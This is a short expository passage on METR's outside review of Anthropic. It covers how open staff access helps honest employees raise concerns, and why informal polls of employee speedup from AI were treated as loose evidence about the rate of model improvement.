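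Outside reviewers give honest employees another way to raise concerns. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. An employee who thinks a published figure is misleading can then say so in an ordinary meeting. This takes much less courage than leaking or resigning, so it should work with people of average character, provided managers don't punish anyone for being too frank.

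Even frank employees can give a reviewer an inaccurate picture. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because feeling faster at one's own tasks is different from improving the company's models faster. The models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. Employees disagreed about how much of that increase was due to AI, and it took internal data and several weeks of analysis to choose between their answers.
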